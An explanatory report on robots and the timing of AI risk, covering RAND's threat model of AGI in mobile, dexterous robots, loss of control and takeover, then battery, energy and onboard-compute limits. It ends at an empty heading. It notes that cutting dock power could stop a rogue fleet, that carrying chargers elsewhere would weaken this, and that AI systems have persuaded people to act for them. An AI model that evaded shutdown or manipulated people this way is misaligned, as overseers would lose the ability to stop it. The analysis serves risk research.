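# Robots, portable computing and the timing of AI risk

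## Why bodies and batteries matter to AI risk

As of late 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) is much better at computer work than at manual work. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved open problems in research mathematics, but most robots still cannot reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. This difference matters to AI risk because an AI system without a body depends on people for everything it cannot do over a network. Capable robots would reduce that dependence. How soon they might do so depends largely on how much energy robots can carry, how good an AI their processors can run, what their hands can do and how fast factories can produce them.

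Robot makers run some of the most informative tests in strangers' homes. In September 2026 the US company Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its humanoid robot had never entered, and had the robot tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robot fully succeeded in 56% of trials, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, or 237 out of 420 by the count in 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). The scoring was strict. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. But Figure had already trained the robot on these chores elsewhere, so the test measured transfer, which means doing a learned task with new objects, in new places or on a new robot without much retraining.

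A narrower trial went more smoothly. In the autumn of 2026, the startup Sunday put its Memo robot into 20 unfamiliar homes to fold laundry. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reported that Memo handled 1,860 items in 121 sessions and ran without remote human control for 99.8% of the task time. That percentage doesn't measure how well the robot folded, and it covers only one chore. Tau Robotics includes kitchens among the tasks for its humanoid cleaner, which it began offering to San Francisco households for $30 an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 homes. Experts cited in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expected wider adoption to take years.

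### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that the perception and mobility of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible to reproduce. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that natural selection refined seeing, walking and grasping over millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People underestimate the older skills because they find them effortless. For example, robots can already do backflips, but DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, counts folding a single towel among their trickiest tasks.

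Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox empirically. He argues that it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it can't predict which ones will turn out easy or hard. The objection doesn't change the present gap, which the home trials measure directly, but it weakens the inference that hands must stay difficult for robots because evolution took so long to develop them.

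At least part of the gap comes from a shortage of training data, which companies can address. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest robot datasets hold about a million episodes, each a full record of one task, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026). Tokens and episodes are not equivalent units, but the text was already on the internet at almost no cost, while somebody has to collect the records of touch and movement. In its test, Figure also trained a second model with the same design and chore data, but without first training it on a large collection of recorded human behavior. That model succeeded in only 9% of trials. The result comes from one company and three chores, but it suggests that more data of the right kind can improve transfer considerably.

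General-purpose models have also begun to control robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, briefly led a benchmark of robot control, ahead of specialized models. But it pauses for seconds before each movement, which is too slow for most robot work. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of tasks with a four-legged robot. Without human help, it was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had been less than a year before. An earlier Claude model had got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* adds that language models are still far from having solved robotics.

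Past forecasts are a reason for caution about such signs. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of predictions, including a Wall Street analyst's 1983 remark that the real market for personal robots was ten years off. In 2005, a South Korean minister expected every Korean household to have a robot by 2020.

### Robots, models and power

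The Stanford Emerging Technology Review defines a robot as an engineered physical object that can sense itself or its surroundings and physically affect the world. A robot needs sensors, actuators such as motors and grippers, a control system that determines its actions, and a source of power. Self-driving cars, drones and factory arms are all robots under this definition. Some robots use no AI, such as surgical robots that a surgeon steers by hand from a console.

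A robot's form factor is its body type, commonly humanoid, four-legged, arm, wheeled or drone. It largely determines how the robot moves, what it can lift and where it can work, and it affects cost and energy use. Humanoids attract investment because people built homes, stairs and tools to fit the human body. Other shapes are often better and cheaper for repetitive assembly or moving materials.

Many recent robots run on a robot foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to control robots on many tasks. The most common design is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains the method through RT-2, the Google model that introduced it in July 2023. Google's researchers sent RT-2 a picture from the robot's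 camera and asked what the robot should do to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. The model returned a short row of numbers that gave the gripper's position, its angles and how far to open or close it. The arm then moved a few inches and the camera took a new picture, a cycle that could repeat dozens of times for a simple task.

Google's staff had spent 17 months steering 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks to produce the training examples. None of those examples involved Taylor Swift. The underlying model had learned to link her name to her face from internet data, and the researchers were excited that the robot arm could use what the model had learned there.

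The size of such a model determines where it can run. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. RT-2's predecessor had 35 million parameters, while the versions of RT-2 had 5 billion to 55 billion. Larger models usually handle unfamiliar objects and instructions better, but they need more memory and calculation for each output. The largest RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and, as Williams notes, could issue only one to three commands a second.

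Onboard compute is the processor and memory that a robot carries. Remote compute means computers, usually in a data center, that run the robot's AI over a network link. RT-2 relied on remote compute because it was too big to run onboard, and Astra is far too big as well. A robot that uses remote compute can use a very capable model, but it stops or falls back on something simpler when the connection fails.

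Onboard compute in turn depends on the battery. A watt measures how fast a machine uses energy, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A hypothetical 1,000 watt-hour battery would last two hours in a robot that draws 500 watts. If 100 of those watts went to the processor, the AI would use a fifth of the charge. A processor that drew twice as much power would shorten the working time to about an hour and 40 minutes. Engineers therefore look at performance per watt, which is the number of calculations a processor does each second for each watt it draws. When this ratio improves, the same battery can run a larger model or keep the robot working longer.

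### The combination that worries RAND

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, September 2025), a paper for the US research organization RAND, considers what would happen if robots were combined with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. It singles out three properties of a robot as dangerous in combination with such an AI.

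- Mobility lets an AI act in places where nobody has installed a machine for it.
- Dexterous manipulation, which is handling objects with the precision and control of force that human hands have, lets an AI use the tools, doors and equipment that people made for themselves.
- Onboard compute, if it is powerful enough to hold the AI, lets a robot go on acting intelligently after someone has cut its network link.

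Each property is useful, and the RAND researchers expect the benefits of capable robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. But they worry about how quickly a harmless fleet could be repurposed. Robots with all three properties might be "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker, in scenarios that range from stalking one person to a coordinated assault on infrastructure. The researchers are more concerned about general-purpose robots than specialized ones, because an attacker who takes over a robot can use all of its abilities. A hijacked humanoid could do much of what a human intruder could, while a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do little harm. The paper's argument is based on what such robots would be able to do, and it gives no estimate of how likely these scenarios are.

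The attacker in these scenarios could also be an AI system. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of humans. Vermeer and colleagues argue that a body would amplify the consequences of losing control, because the system could then act as generally in the physical world as it already can on a computer.

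A robot can also cause harm without being hijacked or having a hostile aim. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written questions and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe and honest in their written answers, but in the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates do not describe real homes, but they are a reason to doubt that a model that behaves well in chat will also behave well when it controls a robot.

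### An underscoped area

Few people study these matters together. In 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving included robotics in "Blind Spots", a series of research notes on areas of AI safety that it considers underscoped, and invited applications for money to work on it. Its guiding questions are, in brief:

- How fast is robotics advancing, and does the form of that progress make an industrial explosion possible?
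- What would such an explosion mean for economic growth, for power and for rivalry between states?
- Does physical reach give AI systems important new ways to cause catastrophic harm?

In an industrial explosion, physical production grows at a rapidly accelerating rate once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. The third question rests on the observation that AI now causes physical harm mostly through people, and that the most dangerous acts need several people to cooperate, any of whom may refuse. Robots would remove that check. Coefficient Giving concedes that the check is already imperfect, because AI systems have persuaded some people to act on their behalf.

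The funder finds plenty of good technical work on robots, but almost nobody studying what the results imply for catastrophic risk or for the balance of power between countries. The more specific gaps it lists include how far progress in self-driving cars or military drones carries over to humanoids, and how to monitor and shut down a machine that can move. This is the funder's judgment rather than a survey of the field.

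Timing is the hardest part to predict. Coefficient Giving cites a finding by the research institute Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation use roughly 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other domains. A lack of data seems to limit these models more than compute does. If companies can get around this with simulation or data from robots already at work, they could increase training compute about a hundredfold before matching frontier models in other domains. Progress could then be much faster than the record of failed predictions suggests.

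### A chain of conditions

Whether robots make AI seriously more dangerous depends on several conditions, most of which build on earlier ones. A mobile robot must carry enough energy to do useful work between charges. Its processor must run a capable model on the energy the motors don't use, unless the model runs elsewhere and the robot reaches it over a network. The robot also needs the skill to finish tasks without human help in places nobody has prepared for it.

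The next condition is having enough robots. A few hundred skilled machines cannot replace a workforce, so much depends on the doubling time of robot production, which is how long yearly output takes to double. Human labor, materials and factory equipment all limit that pace. Self-replication, in which robots and automated factories make more robots and factories, including the parts and machine tools, would ease the limit on labor. The last condition is independence from people. AI systems would reach it when their machines could keep the power stations, mines and chip plants running with no humans left.

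Some dangers require more robotic capability than others. Coefficient Giving points out that a robot that could assassinate a political leader, or run a biological laboratory unaided, might be catastrophic long before anyone could assemble a robot army. A hijacked fleet would need skill and numbers, but not the ability to build more robots. A lasting AI takeover would require the most. Coefficient Giving adopts researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that such a takeover requires independence from people, because an AI that destroyed the humans who maintain its hardware would soon stop running.

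## The energy budget of a mobile robot

Away from a charger, most humanoid robots stop within hours. The battery maker LG Energy Solution puts them at two to four hours per charge, which Hawkins (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Batteries*, compares with industrial shifts of eight to twelve hours. The run time follows from a simple formula:

run time = battery energy / (movement power + computing power + other power)

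If energy is in watt-hours and power is in watts, the result is in hours. Movement power is what the motors draw, including the power needed to hold a pose. Computing power is what the onboard computers draw. The last term covers sensors, radios, cooling and the electronics that control the motors.

### Where the energy goes

*X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the battery output of a 31-kilogram humanoid that can walk on flat feet or roll on wheels. Standing still, the robot drew 74 watts, although its joints did less than one watt of mechanical work. Most of the power went to the computer, the communication modules and the motor electronics. Walking raised the draw to between 128 and 173 watts, so at slow speeds more than half of the energy went to overhead that the robot needs even when standing still. A robot that waits several seconds for a model to choose each movement,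 as it must with GPT-6 Astra, keeps using energy on this overhead while it waits.

Holding a posture also uses energy, because an electric motor needs a steady current to hold a bent joint in place. X2-N drew 12 to 18 watts more when it rolled with bent knees than with straight ones. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein, 2026) splits the power used by one arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid into useful mechanical work, friction and heat in the motor windings. The heat rises with the square of the torque. This heat was the main loss in the shoulder and elbow, while friction was the larger loss in most of the wrist.

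A reach took about 72 joules on average, beyond what the arm needed to hold its neutral position. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so a thousand such reaches would use only about 20 watt-hours. Heavy lifting takes much more energy. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists four hours of battery life for its 90-kilogram Atlas humanoid, but two hours when it lifts heavy loads.

A robot's power draw can also briefly rise far above its average. In its slowest walking test, X2-N averaged 133 watts but at one point drew more than 1,000. Hawkins warns that a battery designed only to store as much energy as possible can lose voltage during such bursts and leave the robot's controllers without enough power. Designers therefore give up some storage so that the battery can deliver power quickly.

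A mobile robot usually uses more energy for movement than for computing. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of research from 2020 to 2024, found that motors dominate energy use and that computing takes a smaller but meaningful share. *Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) attributes about half of a wheeled robot's energy use to its motors and notes that graphics processors, which run most AI models, are raising the computing share.

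### The cost of transport

Engineers compare ways of moving by the cost of transport:

cost of transport = power / (weight × speed)

Cost of transport is the energy a robot uses divided by the product of its weight and the distance it travels. Weight is a force in newtons, about 9.8 per kilogram, so the units cancel. At a listed speed of one meter per second, X2-N had a cost of transport of 1.65 on foot and 0.32 on wheels. Part of that fivefold gap reflects slow walking, since the published energy totals imply that the robot covered only about a third of a meter per second on foot. Wheels reduced power draw by 36%. They are the better choice on flat floors, which is one reason humanoids have no energy advantage in most warehouses.

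People walk efficiently partly because their tendons store energy and return it. In a simulated comparison, *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) found the largest efficiency gaps between humans and a humanoid robot in movements such as jumping, squatting and walking in place, and attributed them to tendon elasticity and muscle behavior.

Better control software can reduce the difference without new hardware. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated G1 under tilted gravity, as if it were always walking gently downhill, and then gradually removed the tilt. Combined with data on human movement, this cut the real robot's forward cost of transport by 16.3%. Without the human data, the saving was 4.5%, too small to distinguish from the variation between trials. Both figures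 count only mechanical work, so the saving in battery energy would be smaller. *ECO* (2026) instead set an explicit limit on energy use during training, and the robot learned to walk with straighter knees and heel-to-toe steps without anyone programming them.

### What a better processor buys

Figure's home humanoid, the Figure 03, carries a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery and runs for five hours, according to *F.03 Battery Development*. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a 0.842-kilowatt-hour battery and a four-hour run time for its 30-kilogram home humanoid, though eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* puts the battery at 0.75 kilowatt-hours. Both run times are company figures, and neither company specifies the workload in detail.

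*Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) studied the Stretch 3, a robot with a wheeled base and a single arm. Its motors and sensors need only 30 watts. The paper estimated that running the AI on remote computers, and keeping only a 6-watt board to transmit data, would lengthen battery life by up to 160%. That implies the onboard computer draws about 64 watts, about twice as much as the rest of the robot.

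| Robot | Battery | Run time | Average draw (calculated) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 2,300 Wh | 5 h | 460 W | Figure |
| NEO | 842 Wh | 4 h | 210 W | 1X |
| Stretch 3, most demanding onboard AI | 216 Wh | 2.3 h (calculated) | 94 W | Pohland and colleagues |
| Stretch 3, remote compute | 216 Wh | 6 h (calculated) | 36 W | Pohland and colleagues |

Suppose a humanoid robot carries 2 kilowatt-hours of energy and uses 400 watts for movement and everything else except computing. With a 100-watt processor, its total draw is close to that of the Figure 03, and it runs for 4.0 hours. A 20-watt processor would extend the run time to 4.8 hours, and one that used no power would extend it only to 5.0. A 700-watt processor would cut it to 1.8 hours.

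Better performance per watt would therefore improve the intelligence of a robot like this more than its battery life. If processors became five times as efficient, the robot could run the same workload for about 46 minutes longer, or it could keep using 100 watts for computing and do five times as many calculations in the same four hours. Most developers would presumably choose the second, because their robots fail at chores more often than they run out of charge during them.

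The rule fails where movement takes little energy, as the Stretch 3 shows, and in small drones, for a different reason. A hypothetical drone with a 20 watt-hour battery that needs 40 watts to hover could fly for 30 minutes. A 10-watt processor would cut that to 24 minutes and a 40-watt one to 15. The rotors would also have to lift the processor and its cooling, which would shorten the flight further. A drone also can't safely use its last few percent of charge because, as ArenaEV points out, an aircraft with an empty battery falls out of the sky.

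A larger battery only partly solves the problem, because the robot has to carry it. Nickel-based lithium-ion batteries store roughly 150 to 275 watt-hours per kilogram. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the 2-kilowatt-hour battery in the illustration would weigh 10 kilograms. If the robot weighs 60 kilograms with one battery and its movement power rises in proportion to its weight, a second battery would extend the run time from 4.0 hours to about 7.1, instead of 8. Finding room for it would also be hard, because the torso is already crowded.

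### The human comparison

A person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day uses about 2.9 kilowatt-hours, an average of roughly 120 watts, of which the brain takes about 20. NEO averages 210 watts, less than twice the human figure. The human average includes sleep, however, and people use several times their resting power during hard physical work.

The brain has a clearer advantage. It handles sight, balance, planning and the control of two hands on 20 watts, while the Stretch 3's computer would need about three times as much power to run software that maps a room. People also store energy in body fat, which holds roughly 9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, about 40 times as much as a good battery. A person can therefore miss several meals and keep working, while a robot that misses a charge stops the same day.

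### Chargers and battery swaps

Because robots store so little energy, they depend on chargers, and companies have lately made more progress on charging than on storage. IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026) reported that Agility Robotics designed its next humanoid, Digit 5, to work for 90 minutes after nine minutes of charging, or ten minutes of work per minute of charging, compared with two for Digit 4. Agility is aiming for more than 20 working hours a day, and customer trials are due to begin in the first half of 2027. The faster cycle requires a more powerful charger. Ignoring losses, the charger must deliver ten times the robot's average draw, or 5 kilowatts for a robot that averages 500 watts.

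Swapping the battery takes even less time. According to Boston Dynamics, Atlas walks to a station and changes its own battery in three minutes, and a depleted battery recharges in an hour and a half. The recharge is shorter than the two hours Atlas can spend on heavy lifting, so one spare per robot should be enough for nearly continuous work. Yicai's *人形机器人现“电量焦虑” 行业正在积极探索换电等不同路线* (2026) called swapping the most practical short-term solution, with solid-state batteries still some way from mass production.

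UBTech's Walker S3, which the Chinese company unveiled in late November 2026, also takes two swappable batteries. *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (TechNode, 2026) gives the company's figure of up to eight hours on a charge. *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026) describes eight-hour shifts on two batteries that swap in 30 seconds. The battery life would be less impressive if the eight hours include swaps, but the robot could cover a working day either way.

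Robots that recharge themselves no longer need a person's help several times a day, but they still need the building, its wiring and a working grid. This dependence has some safety benefit, because an operator who lost control of a fleet could cut power to its docks and expect most of the robots to stop within hours. Cutting power works less well on robots that can use ordinary electricity supplies. Atlas's charger runs on 110 volts, the standard household voltage in the United States, and NEO already plugs itself in. If such a robot could carry its charger to another building, cutting power to its usual dock would only delay it.

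### Ten million robots on the grid

Electricity would not hold back even a very large fleet. As an illustration, suppose 10 million robots each draw 500 watts for 20 hours a day. Each would use 10 kilowatt-hours, and the whole fleet would average about 4.2 gigawatts. That equals four data centers running at one gigawatt each, and AI companies are now building single sites of about that size. For comparison, factories made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, by the estimate of Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

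Remote compute would add to the total. Pohland and colleagues found that a single data-center chip could run a robot control model for four robots about as fast as a separate computer on board each one. If every group of four kept one 700-watt chip busy around the clock, the fleet would need another 1.75 gigawatts, not counting cooling. So the AI could use a large share of the fleet's electricity even if it drew little from the batteries.

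Batteries would not be scarce. Denain and Rivière put world production at about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Ten million robots with 2 kilowatt-hours each would take 1% of one year's output, or 2% with a spare battery for every robot. Electricity would also cost little. 1X told eWeek that its NEO robot uses less than a dollar's worth a day, while a subscription costs $499 a month. Energy becomes a harder problem if robots must also build and supply the industry that makes them.

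### What wears out first

Robot batteries have improved quickly, though partly through gains that companies can't repeat indefinitely. Figure reports that energy density rose 94% over three generations of its battery, the first of which was a bulky external backpack. It credits much of this gain to packaging, such as making the battery case part of the torso's structure. Further gains will depend more on the cells. The Chinese manufacturer CATL has made cells for aircraft that store up to 350 watt-hours per kilogram, about a quarter more than the best ordinary ones, but ArenaEV describes their cost as astronomical. If, for illustration, cells improved by 5% a year, the energy they store per kilogram would take about 14 years to double.

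Batteries also wear out, but over months or years. Faisal says each Walker S3 battery is rated for 3,000 charges. Agility hasn't published a figure for Digit 5. If Digit 5's battery also lasted 3,000 charges, charging it every 99 minutes would wear it out in about seven months. A robot that can swap its own battery could install a new one, but somebody would have to deliver it first.

Joints may need maintenance much sooner. 1X rates NEO's tendon drives, the cables and motors that move its limbs, for 2 million load cycles at normal force. At one cycle a second, roughly the pace of a walking leg, that is 23 days of continuous use. At three times the normal force, the rating falls to 100,000 cycles, or 28 hours at the same pace. Household work is much less intense, but a robot on a factory line could reach these limits in weeks or months. 1X offers to replace the part within a day.

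Ning and colleagues recorded wear and failures in tests of the robot X2-N. It succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts to switch from wheels to feet under its full weight. Causes of failure across the tests included overheated joints, low battery power and loose screws that let part of an ankle separate from its bearing. The play in one ankle joint grew about tenfold with extended use. X2-N is a research prototype with an unusually complicated ankle, so commercial robots should do better. But a humanoid has many parts that can fail. As an illustration, if each of 50 joints ran for 10,000 hours on average between failures, and any one failure stopped the robot, it would stop about every 200 hours, or every ten days at 20 hours of use a day.

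Wear and repair limit a robot more than battery capacity does if it has to work unattended for weeks within reach of a charger. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee contrasts prototypes that need repair after a few days with the human body, which heals its own cuts and can work for decades. He thinks a robot that went back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would make no economic sense. Ajeya Cotra thinks robots' cognitive abilities are the more likely bottleneck.

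Her view is somewhat persuasive here because repair is itself a skill. Boston Dynamics builds Atlas from modules that customers can replace on site, and a sufficiently dexterous robot could in principle replace another robot's modules. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could cope with weekly breakdowns by constantly repairing or replacing them. But he doubts this would work for the millions of bodies he expects a self-sufficient AI to need.

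## How capable an AI can run on a robot's own processor

The best robot computers of late 2026 can run language models with tens of billions of parameters on roughly 100 watts, the power allotted to computing in the battery example above. They can't run the strongest models, mainly because they have too little memory to hold one and can't read from that memory fast enough.

### Power, memory size and bandwidth

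Power limits how many calculations the processor can do each second without overheating or draining the battery too quickly. Memory size limits how large a model the robot can run. Memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which the processor can read data from memory, limits how quickly the model can respond.

Bandwidth matters because a language model produces its output one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to read every active parameter, meaning every parameter that takes part in producing that token. The processor's internal memory is far too small to keep them all, so it fetches them again from the main memory chips for the next token. This sets an upper limit on speed:

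tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

A byte is eight bits, so a 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte. Real systems run somewhat below the limit because they also have to read intermediate results from the text and images the model has already processed. A model needs memory for those results as well as for its parameters.

The rule applies to a single stream of output. Data centers get around it by serving many users at once, since reading the parameters once can produce the next token for all of them. A robot usually computes only its own next word or movement.

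### The leading robot computers

NVIDIA's Deepu Talla called the company's Jetson T5000 the most powerful computing module for humanoids, according to *英伟达发布多款物理AI产品，两款机器人计算模组明年上市* (郑, 2026). That is the seller's opinion, but 1X and Boston Dynamics are among the companies building on the Jetson Thor family, which includes the T5000. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists the module as having 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory, a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second and a power draw of 40 to 130 watts.

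NVIDIA plans to sell two smaller versions of the T5000 from early 2027. The T3000 has 32 GB of memory and draws 70 watts, and the T2000 has 16 GB and draws 40 watts. The T3000 has less than half the T5000's calculating speed but the same bandwidth. NVIDIA says the T3000 and T5000 run language and robot models about equally fast, as the bandwidth rule would predict.

Tesla designs its own chips for its cars and its Optimus humanoid, but the public figures for them are less certain. SemiAnalysis put the bandwidth of the current chip, AI4, at 224 GB per second, while Electrek gives about 384. AI4's successor, AI5, should have about five times the bandwidth and eight to ten times the raw computing power, according to *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip* (Alvarez, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimated AI5's bandwidth from a photograph at 768 to 1,536 GB per second, assuming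 the chip uses the fast memory found in graphics cards. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has since said that it uses a low-power type, which is usually slower.

*Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reported Musk's claim that AI5 could deliver two to three times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's products. Alvarez also cites an unofficial estimate that an AI5 system could draw up to about 800 watts under heavy load. If that is right, Optimus would have to run the chip well below full speed. With the chip drawing 800 watts, the illustrative humanoid with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would last an hour and 40 minutes. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw Computing Power* (2026) reports that Optimus robots and Tesla's training clusters will be the first to use AI5.

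### Three models on these computers

The table applies the rule to three models at 4 bits per parameter. The speeds are illustrative, and those for AI5 assume 1,120 GB per second, five times the lower figure for AI4. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026 for anyone to download, uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token.

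| Model | Size of parameters | Read per token | Jetson T5000, 128 GB | Tesla AI5, 96 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, dense | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 78 tokens/s | 320 tokens/s |
| 62 billion, dense | 31 GB | 31 GB | 8.8 tokens/s | 36 tokens/s |
| Ergo | 550 GB | 27.5 GB | does not fit | does not fit |

The 7-billion-parameter model fits easily on every computer described here. The 62-billion-parameter model fits on the T5000 and AI5, but on a T3000 it would leave only 1 GB of memory for everything else. The Ergo model needs more than four times the memory of a T5000. If it did fit, it would run slightly faster than the 62-billion-parameter model, at up to 9.9 tokens a second.

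Nine tokens a second is fast enough for conversation, since people read roughly five or six a second, but slow for a model that reasons at length before it acts. A plan that takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning would need almost four minutes on the 62-billion-parameter model and about 26 seconds on the 7-billion-parameter one. If a vision-language-action model used eight tokens for each movement command, as RT-2 did, the smaller model could issue almost ten commands a second and the larger about one.

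Developers avoid some of this delay by dividing the work between two models. Figure's *Helix* (2025) described a humanoid controller that runs both on the robot. A 7-billion-parameter model interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and an 80-million-parameter model turns the result into joint movements 200 times a second. The large model can be slow as long as the situation doesn't change faster than the model updates its interpretation.

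The T5000's calculating speed hardly limits how fast a model produces output. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, and the T5000 can do up to 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations a second. That would be enough for more than 8,000 tokens a second from the 62-billion-parameter model, but the memory can supply data for fewer than nine. Calculating speed matters more when the robot takes in camera images or long instructions, because the processor can handle many input tokens at once.

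Maheshwari's measured speeds are higher than the rule's maximum because NVIDIA ran up to eight requests at once and counted their combined output. The T5000 produced 151 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of 8 billion parameters, while the rule gives at most 68 at 4 bits. NVIDIA also tested the T5000's predecessor, the Jetson AGX Orin, which has a bandwidth of about 205 GB per second. Llama 3.1 8B ran 1.34 times as fast on the T5000, which is almost exactly the increase in bandwidth, although NVIDIA advertises up to 7.5 times the computing power. Some other models gained much more, running up to 4.9 times as fast, presumably because the combined requests and newer software made better use of the extra computing power.

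A robot could store Ergo but be unable to use it well. The T5000 developer kit includes a one-terabyte solid-state drive, which has room for all 550 GB of the model. Suppose the drive delivers 10 GB per second, the main memory holds as much of the model as it can, and the model uses all its parts equally often. The computer would have to read about 21 GB from the drive for each token, so it would produce about one token every two seconds. A 100-token answer would take about three and a half minutes.

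### Making models smaller

The most direct method is quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. Going from 16 to 4 cuts the memory a model needs by three quarters and raises the limit that memory bandwidth sets on its speed fourfold. The loss of ability is usually small at 8 bits, modest at 4 and steep below that. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2023) reports more than 35,000 experiments on models of up to 176 billion parameters, in which a larger model at 4 bits almost always beat a smaller one at higher precision that used the same amount of memory.

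That advantage may shrink. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that quantizing a finished model does more damage the more data it was trained on. They tested models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. But the effect should be worst for the compact models that companies now train on very large amounts of text to make the most of each parameter.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an example of how performance falls with size. The full model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest for American high school students. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 7 billion solved 55.5%. Cutting the size about twentyfold lowered the score by seven percentage points, and cutting it further to about a fifth lowered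 the score by another 17.

Factual knowledge is harder to compress than reasoning. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and measured how much they could recall. The models stored at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. That may be enough for a household robot, but a robot that had to repair unfamiliar industrial equipment without a network link might need more.

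The third method, the mixture-of-experts design, divides much of the model into sections called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Ergo uses this design. It reduces bandwidth and calculation but not memory, since all the experts must stay loaded in case the model needs them for the next token. In Maheshwari's tests, a Qwen3 model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time produced 226 tokens a second, compared with 79 for a dense Qwen3 model of about the same total size.

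A mixture-of-experts model is usually less capable than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. As a rule of thumb, it is about as capable as a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameters, which is about 246 billion for Ergo. At 4 bits, a dense model of that size would take up 123 GB, nearly filling a T5000's memory, and produce about two tokens a second. A robot designer therefore has to choose between this slow dense model and a mixture-of-experts model that would run acceptably but doesn't fit.

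### Less memory, for now

A memory shortage is pushing robot makers toward smaller models. *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* (박, 2026) reported that Tesla cut the planned memory of AI6, the chip after AI5, from 216 to 144 GB. Musk also announced that AI5 would have 72 GB instead of 144, then raised it to 96 the next day. At 72 GB, Tesla would have been almost the only customer for its supplier's smallest memory configuration.

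Memory is scarce because data centers have begun to use the same low-power memory as phones and robots, and manufacturers earn more by selling to data centers. NVIDIA presents the T3000 as a way to reduce costs while memory is expensive. The company says better software has let UBTech and Agile Robots save up to 15 GB of memory per robot, enough to move from a 64 GB module to a 32 GB one.

*Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Musk expects the memory cut to have a negligible effect on performance, because bandwidth constrains Optimus more than memory size does and Tesla has kept the planned bandwidth. The bandwidth rule supports this for a model of a few billion parameters. But the cut lowers the maximum size of model the robot could run later. At 4 bits per parameter, 144 GB holds at most 288 billion parameters and 96 GB holds at most 192 billion. 박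 notes that nobody can check the effect until Tesla mass-produces the chips and robots.

### How quickly the gap is closing

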